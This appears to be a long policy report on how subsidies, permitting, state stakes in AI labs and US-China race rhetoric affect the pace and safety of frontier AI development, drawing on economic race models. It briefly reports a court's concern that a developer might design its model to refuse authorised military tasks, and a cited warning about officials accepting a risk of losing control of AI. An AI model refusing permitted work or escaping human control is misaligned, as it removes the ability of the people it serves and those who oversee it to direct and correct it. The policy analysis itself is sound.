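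The gigafactories would also start far behind. According to Stan, they would more than double the EU's AI compute. But *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that in 2025 the EU had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute, while the United States had about 75 percent. By December 2025, one OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 advanced chips, the minimum for one of the larger gigafactories. Construction of the gigafactories should begin in 2027. They may help European companies use AI and train smaller models, but they are unlikely to bring a new developer close enough to the leaders to put more pressure on them.

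Subsidies for users can also end up with developers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a business that pays a developer for a model and adapts it for its own customers, while the government pays part of the bill for each use. A small subsidy can benefit everyone involved. In other cases, a subsidy makes the developer abandon a strategy of charging little now to keep the customer later. The developer then raises its fee by more than the subsidy, and the business pays more than it would without help. The paper does not model safety, but its result means that a government subsidizing access cannot assume that the user keeps the benefit.

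The comparison with private spending would change if investors became less willing to fund AI development. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of worries about this spending. A developer that can easily raise money may use a grant to pay for a data centre it would have built anyway, while one that investors have turned down may be able to build only because of the grant. The same amount of public money could therefore speed up development much more in a downturn than in a boom. State shareholdings could also have a larger effect in a downturn, because they can keep a struggling company in business.

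### Electricity, land and permits

Governments can also affect the supply of compute without spending much, by deciding how quickly companies may build data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, which is large but too small to train the most advanced models. An American centre of this size would be worth about $10 billion over its lifetime, and setbacks would reduce that value by the following amounts.

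| Change to a 100-megawatt US data centre | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | 543 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 441 |
| Loss of typical state tax breaks | 338 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |
| Opening three months late | 178 |
| Loss of the federal right to deduct equipment costs at once | 61 |

These figures come from a financial model, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues call its conclusions tentative because much of the relevant information is secret. The ranking is more reliable than the exact amounts. At full capacity, the centre would earn nearly $200 million a month, so typical state tax breaks are worth less than two months of revenue. Most of the construction budget goes to chips and other computing equipment, which cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour would save little.

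The results also explain why companies hurry to build. A developer that gets its compute earlier can train a better model sooner, which brings in customers and gives its researchers better tools for building the next model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a company should be willing to pay at least double the US price for electricity to open a data center a year sooner.

Construction times vary greatly between countries. A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude early planning and the effects of the war in Iran, which could delay projects in the Emirates. In Britain, the wait for a grid connection alone is roughly three years in Scotland and can exceed five elsewhere, although some developers avoid it by generating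 their own power. South Korea has delayed more than half of its power-grid upgrades in recent years.

Faster construction could do more for these countries than moderate subsidies. If India shortened its projects by a year, it would rise from fifth to second among the ten countries for the value of a new data centre. The United States, normally second, would fall to fifth if its projects took a year longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that only very large subsidies make a significant difference, and advise governments not to spend scarce money on such a profitable industry. France has taken the cheaper approach of identifying sites where companies can build large data centres quickly.

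Some evidence from the industry suggests that money is not always what holds companies back. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity, according to Fitzgerald. That cut was larger than the EU's firm commitment to its gigafactories. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published in 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, described access to electricity as the binding constraint on adding compute. In 2023, a new source of electricity took an average of five years to connect to the American grid, up from less than two in the early 2000s.

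Public opposition can also stop projects. The Climate and Community Institute, which campaigns against the current expansion of data centres, says local opposition helped block or stall 48 American projects worth $156 billion in 2025. The group has reason to emphasise its allies' successes, and stalled projects may later go ahead or move elsewhere. But even if only a tenth of that investment were permanently lost, the loss would exceed the EU's planned public contribution.

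Electricity and permits therefore probably affect the supply of compute more than subsidies do, at least while private money is plentiful. Their effect on safety is less clear. A country that speeds up permits for everyone makes compute cheaper for all the developers that build there, and in Jensen and colleagues' model this increases danger if θ is greater than α/β. But the model does not represent timing, so it cannot show what happens when a developer gets the same compute a year earlier. Faster permits might also have little effect on the world's total supply of compute. If chip factories are already producing all they can, a country that builds faster mainly attracts chips that would have gone elsewhere.

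Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour such a shift towards democracies but say they do not want AI development to accelerate overall. They argue that because companies value speed so highly, a government that can shorten the wait for approval can ask for something in return, such as clean energy, investment in the grid or a commitment to pay certain taxes. A government could use the same bargaining power to ask for safety work, though officials would have to decide what counts as safety work and check that developers had done it.

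## What happens when a government backs or owns an AI company?

A government can back an AI company by guaranteeing its debts, buying its shares or becoming a major customer. It can also take the company over, or merge several labs into one national project. The main argument for doing so is that fewer labs would race less. The main argument against is that a government with a stake in a lab may regulate it less, and foreign governments may push their own labs harder in response.

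### How the number of labs affects racing

In Gan's model, each additional lab makes the others less willing to wait. With two labs, each counts half of the danger its speed creates for the industry, while with four, each counts only a quarter and can take the prize from three rivals instead of one. Both changes raise the racing hurdle, which is the amount of hazard a month of delay must remove before a lab will accept the delay.

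| Number of labs | Racing hurdle (% a month) | Compute for capability research (%) | Chance of catastrophe (%) | Racing hurdle if each lab adds its own danger (% a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 11 | 53 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50 | 75 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95 | 81 | 8.0 |

The top row and last column are calculated from Gan's formulas, and the other figures are Gan's own. A single lab develops at the same pace as labs under a common rule because it has no rival to beat and its own business bears all the risk it creates.

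The first hurdle column is based on the assumption that total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, so each of four labs contributes a quarter of it. In the last column, every lab adds a fixed amount of danger. The hurdle then peaks at three labs and falls slightly with a fourth, because the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's total value. Research effort therefore doesn't necessarily rise with the number of labs. Total danger still rises in the cases Gan computed, because there are more labs where something can go wrong. Under this assumption, going from three labs to two would hardly slow the other two, and would help mainly by removing one source of danger.

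Each lab in Gan's model brings its own compute, so a world with fewer labs also has less compute, whereas a real merger would pool the labs' compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies an industry with a fixed pool of resources, which companies divide between speed and safety. It also finds that splitting the pool among more companies shifts resources towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives.

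In their model, once the number of companies passes a critical threshold, all of them race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they reduce the risk of catastrophe when the number of companies is below the threshold and increase it when the number is above. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is close to a policy of national champions.

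Competition can also make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the decision to release a risky technology. If being first brings a large advantage, companies release too early. But a company may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk itself. When companies are waiting for each other, a merger could bring a release forward. The leading AI developers release models so often that the case where companies release too early seems to describe them better.

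### One national project and a foreign rival

Gan's model includes only domestic labs. If the United States merged its labs into one and China had a single lab of equal strength, the two labs would still race each other. With the prize and other assumptions unchanged, each would have a hurdle of 5.0 percent, 20 times the hurdle under a common rule.

However, the prize might change. If both governments believed that the winning country would get all the value, Gan's formula would give a hurdle of 8.0 percent, almost as high as for three competing companies. The model by Armstrong and colleagues has a similar tradeoff between the number of teams and their enmity. When teams know nothing about capabilities, two teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster choose the same safety level as four teams with half that enmity. So if a merger made the contest between countries more hostile,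 it could remove most of the rivalry at home without making the race much safer.

Closer ties between governments and AI labs could increase hostility between the United States and China. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that if the United States treats advanced AI only as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will see every tie between an American lab and the government as part of a containment strategy. Both governments may then bring their labs under closer control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. It also predicts that racing will encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. These predictions are untested, since neither country has yet merged its leading labs.

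A single project would have no domestic rival close behind, so it could spend the months of the country's lead over China on safety work. Pooling compute might also lengthen that lead. But a common rule for separate labs would give them the same time for safety work. The argument for merging them therefore depends on whether a government could enforce such a rule, and inspectors may find it easier to monitor one project than five.

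Merging also has risks that race models leave out. If a single project misjudges a danger, there is no independent domestic lab at the same level to notice. Whoever controlled the project would also have great power over the rest of the country. And a takeover might drive away the lab's best researchers. The Cairo Review gives this as a reason for China not to seize its labs, because a nationalised lab that lost them could fall behind even with privileged access to compute. In the US, departing researchers might start new companies, restoring some of the domestic competition the merger was meant to end.

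A government could run a cautious lab alongside private labs instead of merging them. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a public project that puts safety before speed can make private companies more careful too. Gan's results suggest a limited effect. If one of three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all three jointly, the other two reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. The benefit also depends on the government being more cautious than the companies, which is doubtful if it started the project to beat another country.

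The United States has so far increased its influence over labs without owning them. The Cairo Review calls this "soft nationalization" and describes three stages. The government first gets information through testing and reporting, then gains a say over training and release, and finally brings labs into classified work with priority access to chips and power. The article considers a full takeover unlikely without a crisis, and interprets the mention of "potential nationalization" in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn as contingency planning.

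### Public shares and guarantees

In June 2026, the Trump administration was discussing a stake in OpenAI, but the terms were not final, according to *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026). *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (NBC Palm Springs, 2 July 2026) describes a preliminary proposal in which each leading American AI company would put 5 percent of its shares into a public fund. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion. The fund might resemble Alaska's, which invests state oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. A deal of this size would probably need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals supported it.

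Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, wrote in The Wire China in 2026 that President Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both favoured some kind of public fund through which ordinary people would share in AI's profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed similar ideas.

Giving the government the shares would not by itself change how hard the labs race. If every lab handed over 5 percent, its other owners would keep 95 percent of both the prize and the ordinary business. Neither the ratio between the two nor the racing hurdle in Gan's model would change. Any effect on safety would have to come from what the government did as a shareholder.

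Zhang argues that a government with shares in a lab would have a conflict of interest, and might hesitate to intervene against the lab over safety, competition or harmful content. The financial part of this conflict looks small, because the federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. A safety rule that reduced OpenAI's profits would cost the government far more in lost tax than in lost returns on a 5 percent stake. The political part could be larger. If every citizen received a dividend from AI companies, a rule that lowered the dividend would be more unpopular than one that only lowered tax revenue.

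While OpenAI was in talks to offer the government a stake, the White House asked it to limit the launch of a new model to a small group of approved partners, according to NBC Palm Springs. The request shows that officials were willing to intervene when the government owned no shares in the company, but nobody yet knows whether they would do so as shareholders.

A large enough stake could have the opposite effect to the one Zhang fears. A government that controlled every domestic lab would gain nothing when one overtook another, and would want the pace that was best for all of them together. But a 5 percent stake would not give it that control, and a stake in only one lab would give it a reason to favour that lab.

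Zhang also warns that state ownership could create companies that are "too big to fail". In 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's computing infrastructure, but she soon said that OpenAI was not seeking one. With such a guarantee, taxpayers would cover lenders' losses if the company could not repay its loans. Lenders would charge less interest and examine the company less closely, so it could build faster and take larger financial risks.

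The effect on racing depends on which losses the government covers. If it rescued any lab that fell behind, labs would lose less by coming second, and in Gan's model this would make them more willing to wait. If it also paid for the damage a company's models caused, the company would have less reason to prevent accidents. A guarantee for data-centre loans does neither directly, but mainly makes compute cheaper, with the mixed effects on safety that Jensen and colleagues found for subsidies.

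### The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also influence safety as a customer. The clearest case is a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms had always prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

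In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. It kept the one on autonomous weapons because it argued that Claude was not reliable enough for them, and the one on surveillance because it argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause requires every supplier to give up restrictions of this kind, so a company that insists on them risks losing the work to one that does not.

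Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic did not agree within three days, the department would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or it might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

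The penalty went far beyond the contract in dispute. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This raises the expected cost of insisting on safety terms for other developers, even those that sell little to the military.

Two courts, applying different laws, have reached different conclusions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. She accepted that the department could choose its suppliers, but blocked the wider bans covering other agencies and contractors' unrelated business. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority held that the department reasonably feared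 Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own work.

Supporters of the department see this as a question of who commands the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That concern is reasonable for a weapon that might fail in battle. But "lawful" is a weak safety standard where the law has not caught up with the technology, and a use can be lawful even if the model is too unreliable for it.

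The case shows that a government that wants AI for military strength may treat a developer's safety limits as an obstacle. It concerns how a customer may use a finished model, so it is not evidence that Anthropic or any other developer cut its safety research or trained models faster.

A developer also keeps some bargaining power if the government wants its model. Immediately after the bans, the department was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic, and by August the government was discussing work with the company on its newer model, Mythos. This gives even a cautious developer a reason to race, because it can more easily refuse a customer's terms if no rival has a model as good.

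State ownership would have prevented the conflict, because the company could not have refused. An official in charge of a national lab could have dropped the restrictions, probably without a public argument or a court case. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. If the decision stands, other developers will know that the department can shut them out of defence work for refusing to remove a safety limit.

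## Does talk of a race with China change what companies and governments do?

American companies and officials have claimed since 2017 that the United States must beat China in AI. They have used the claim to argue for export controls, defence contracts and data centres, and against several safety rules. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a government that spreads fear of a rival's victory makes its own developers less careful. In practice, though, developers have often tried to convince the government that a rival's victory is a threat.

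### From China's 2017 plan to the AI Action Plan

In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing such a race to the reaction to that plan. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The Transformer article concentrates on people who stood to gain from the idea of a race, and its author has also written a paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who calls the race a fiction.

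Talk of a race with China had its clearest effect on policy through the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its 2021 report called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind these controls, had worked at the commission.

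After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give lasting dominance to whichever country built it first. On that view, coming second is worth almost nothing, which corresponds to a prize share close to 1 in Gan's model.

The Trump administration kept the goal of winning the race but defined winning differently. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology. He preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips, because he thought a ban on selling them would encourage China to make its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed. Anthropic also wanted to beat China but favored tighter controls on chip sales. Since the same goal can justify either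 selling chips to China or withholding them, belief in a race does not explain why a government chose one policy over the other.

### What companies wanted

Defence suppliers used talk of a race with China to win business. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, and Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. The lobbying may have helped, but the armed forces would probably have bought more AI anyway as the technology improved.

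In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal. The proposals included faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules for training data, which would have saved OpenAI money regardless of what China did.

Companies have also used China to oppose regulation in general, but their descriptions of China have varied. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese competitors, a warning that presents China as having too few rules. At the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia, cautioned against adopting China's regulations, which suggests it has too many. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of those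 hearings, found that industry witnesses first linked American values to freedom from regulation, and that several senators then took up the theme.

People who believe in a race with China can also support safeguards. President Biden's farewell address called for safeguards and said that America must lead China in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes senators from both parties who said at a May 2025 hearing that they wanted to beat China. At the same hearing, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". That condition allows many safety measures but excludes any that work by making developers wait.

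### What became of the rules

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. The Republican platform promised to repeal the order six months before President Trump returned to office, and he revoked it on his first day back. DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as some of the best American ones, the same day. R1 did not prompt the repeal, but it gave the administration another justification for it. Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

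California's SB 1047 was the first American bill that would have required AI companies to safety-test powerful models before release. Opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether anyone used them for something risky, and could give the public a false sense of security. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worried about curtailing innovation. He did not mention China, and his concern about competitiveness would apply even if China had no AI industry.

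A year later, Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to undergo the yearly outside audits that SB 1047 would have required. California delayed and weakened its rules but did not abandon them. The China argument was only one of several that opponents used.

Appeals to the race with China have failed at least once at the federal level. In 2025, the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The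 order described the United States as being in a race with its adversaries, but it could not repeal any state law by itself. By September 2026, Congress was still divided over AI rules and had not acted, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

Companies have kept trying to change policy through elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that it says "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

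European officials fear falling behind both the United States and China. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission presented the change as part of a wider effort to simplify digital rules and make Europe more competitive. It also proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

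The proposed delay matters less for frontier developers than it might appear, because the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025 and the Commission did not propose postponing them. Those duties include assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from the most capable models. The proposal mainly affected people who might be harmed by a bad automated decision about a job or a loan.

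### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

In these disputes, officials who invoked China were usually on the same side as much of the industry, but in September 2026 they had to answer companies that wanted to go slower. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to pace its development so that safety work could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly agreed.

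Trump replied the next day that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Reuters' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). He also said critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation, without giving details, and said winning would itself help address the risks.

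Trump therefore gave at least two reasons, and only one was about China. Someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary has no reason to slow down even without a rival. His answer does not show whether he would have supported a slowdown if China had been far behind.

Speaker Mike Johnson's argument relied more heavily on China. On television that Sunday, he said that China would "overlap" the United States if the government began regulating AI development (Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026)). Two days later, he told reporters that the country would lose its edge under a moratorium, but that companies could regulate themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026)).

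These positions are hard to reconcile. If slower American progress would let China overtake the United States, it would do so whether Congress imposed the slowdown or the companies chose it. Johnson's approach also leaves each company to act alone, which race models suggest it will be reluctant to do. He did, however, support independent auditors and more transparency from developers.

In June, before Amodei's call, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth (2026), *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Days before the call, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)).

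At a House hearing on 15 September, however, Bessent's main answer on safety was liability: he said the best guarantee of safety was that developers "are liable for what they build and generate". He accused the labs of offering to slow down in exchange for an exemption from liability (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026)). But Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety without breaking antitrust law. The waiver would not exempt a company from paying for harm its model caused, although OpenAI had separately backed an Illinois bill to limit that kind of liability.

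Bessent cited competition with China to argue for more American open-source models. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that he told Congress Chinese companies were distilling closed American models, or using their answers to train other models. Open models might win foreign users away from Chinese products, but Chinese developers could also download and build on them.

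The administration also continued to talk to China. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Bessent said on 16 September that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks". Four days later, he proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. The White House accord with the leading American companies, signed the same month, added safety controls and audits.

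In September 2026, the China argument worked mainly against limits on the speed of AI development. Officials were willing to consider liability, audits and incident alerts, none of which would directly make a developer wait. These measures do not include a joint slowdown, the most effective measure in Gan's scenario.

### Is the race a fiction?

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a US-China race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is a "dangerous fiction". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him attributing it almost entirely to "US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a longer version of his argument. He says that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that China's government has mostly had other aims for AI. He also says that many of the people promoting the idea of a US-China race benefit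 from it through investments or lighter regulation, and that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

On this account, the fiction is dangerous because it could become true. If American officials act as though China is racing, Chinese officials may decide they have to race too. Transformer reports one small piece of evidence for this. When the Action Plan came out in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said its opening line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

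The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives an idea of how much such a reaction could matter. Suppose two teams know nothing about each other's capabilities and µ is 1. If neither minds who wins, both take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero. Now suppose one team comes to believe that a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, while the other still does not mind who wins. The fearful team does best by lowering its safety level to about 0.82. It then wins two thirds of the time, so the risk of disaster is about 12 percent. If the second team becomes equally fearful, the risk rises to 50 percent, as in the earlier example.

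This example does not come from the paper, and the model does not cover how fear spreads. But the example shows why Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is about more than whether American officials have described China correctly. One side's mistaken belief causes some danger by itself, and much more if the other side comes to share it.

Defenders of the race framing reply that the rivalry is real and that ignoring it would be reckless. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually recognise the importance of AGI, and that the free world's survival was at stake. He later started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres, so he profits if others act on his warning. His financial interest is a reason to check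 the argument carefully, but the argument may still be right.

The gap between the two countries' models is small. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Stanford estimate that the best American models were only 2.7 percent ahead in performance. It also quotes JPMorgan's view that two Chinese open-weight models released that summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came close to the American frontier. A rival this close could take the lead during an American pause even if its government had never aimed for superintelligence.

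Both sides can therefore be right about the present, since Chinese companies can be serious competitors while their government pursues something other than AGI. It is harder to say how China would respond if American developers slowed down, which nobody has tested. Amodei called the possibility that China would carry on regardless the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and warned about the danger of extinction, concluded that countries needed to coordinate because otherwise they risked "running the same race with China".

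The first Chinese reactions were suspicious. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the state newspaper Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Amodei had combined his call with a request for stronger controls on chip exports to China, which made this interpretation easier. China's foreign ministry criticised "fear-mongering" and said all parties should promote open and inclusive development. These public statements may not reflect what Chinese officials would accept in negotiations.

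### Have developers changed their behaviour?

Several companies dropped limits on military work as the government began to treat AI as a matter of national security. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI changed its rules in January 2024 to let armed forces use its models. Meta offered its Llama models to American security agencies that November, and in February 2025 Google ended its long-standing ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance. Google gave global competition for leadership in AI as a reason for the change and said that democracies should lead, though defence contracts are also worth a lot of money.

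It is much less certain that talk of China made any developer train or release models sooner. Lobbyists' use of the argument is weak evidence of this, because a company that wants lighter regulation has reason to talk about China whether or not it worries about Chinese competitors. American labs would have commercial reasons to hurry even if nobody in Washington mentioned China.

Talk of a race could still affect the speed of AI development indirectly, by making governments unwilling to impose a common rule. The replies to Amodei are the best evidence for this. The heads of three competing labs had said they wanted to go slower, and both the president and the Speaker cited China as a reason not to require them to.

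## Does China's industrial policy push its developers to race?

China's national programmes mainly reward companies for using AI and running it on Chinese chips. None of the programmes described below pays a developer for reaching general AI before the Americans. Chinese labs still compete hard with one another, and local governments add to the pressure because each wants a famous AI company of its own.

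### What the state pays for

The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China more self-reliant in technology. It also launches AI Plus, an initiative to bring AI into strategic sectors of the economy, as Lin reports in *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026). The plan's wording on general AI is more cautious.

Much of the support is infrastructure. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) quotes the official slogan "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". Since 2022, a national project has moved computing to western provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu, where land and electricity are cheap. Officials plan wind, solar and nuclear plants together with the data centres they will supply. The state also pays to train AI researchers. This support lowers costs for the leading lab and weaker ones alike, so it does little to raise the prize for coming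 first.

Cities offer subsidies too. In 2026, Beijing was enrolling companies in a voucher scheme that helps pay for computing time, according to Lawfare.

Of China's programmes, the national AI fund looks most like support for a champion, because it invested in DeepSeek. The government set it up in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan from the third phase of its semiconductor fund. Angela Zhang argues in The Wire China that the AI fund therefore shares the semiconductor fund's aim of reducing China's dependence on foreign chips. Its investments range from chip design to applications. Zhang thinks the state invested in DeepSeek mainly to make the company's models work well with Chinese hardware. DeepSeek's models are popular around the world, so if they run best on Chinese chips, more developers will want those chips.

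The size of the national fund's investment supports Zhang's interpretation. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, in June 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion himself, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion (Eastmoney, *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资，AI赛道再添重磅催化*, 2026). The national fund put in about 1 billion, or 2 percent of the total, and the company register shows that it received roughly 0.28 percent of DeepSeek in return (Eastmoney, *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股*, 2026). DeepSeek could easily have raised the fund's share elsewhere, so the investment probably did not speed up its work much.

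The state may be taking a bigger role. In October 2026, DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more from investors that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Lin points out that Beijing has the legal power to make companies do what it wants, so a small shareholding also understates the government's influence.

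### Chips before models

Beijing has asked its labs to accept worse chips, which is the clearest sign of its priorities. Yu describes procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance that push state-linked data centres to buy from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers instead of Nvidia. The aim is to guarantee domestic chips a minimum level of demand while they improve. Most advanced work still runs on imported chips.

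When the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. The H200 was better than the Chinese alternatives and would have helped Chinese labs train stronger models. A government whose first aim was to win a race to general AI would have had good reason to encourage the purchases, even if it also wanted a domestic chip industry in the long run.

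Analysts disagree about why China emphasises the use of AI over the most advanced models. One explanation is that China has no choice, because American export controls leave it short of compute. Another, which an article in American Affairs argues for, is that the state is sincerely betting on spreading AI through the economy, not settling for second place. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the emphasis partly to constraints such as the export controls and partly to Beijing's own policy. The H200 decision favours the second explanation, since Beijing turned down a chance to ease the shortage.

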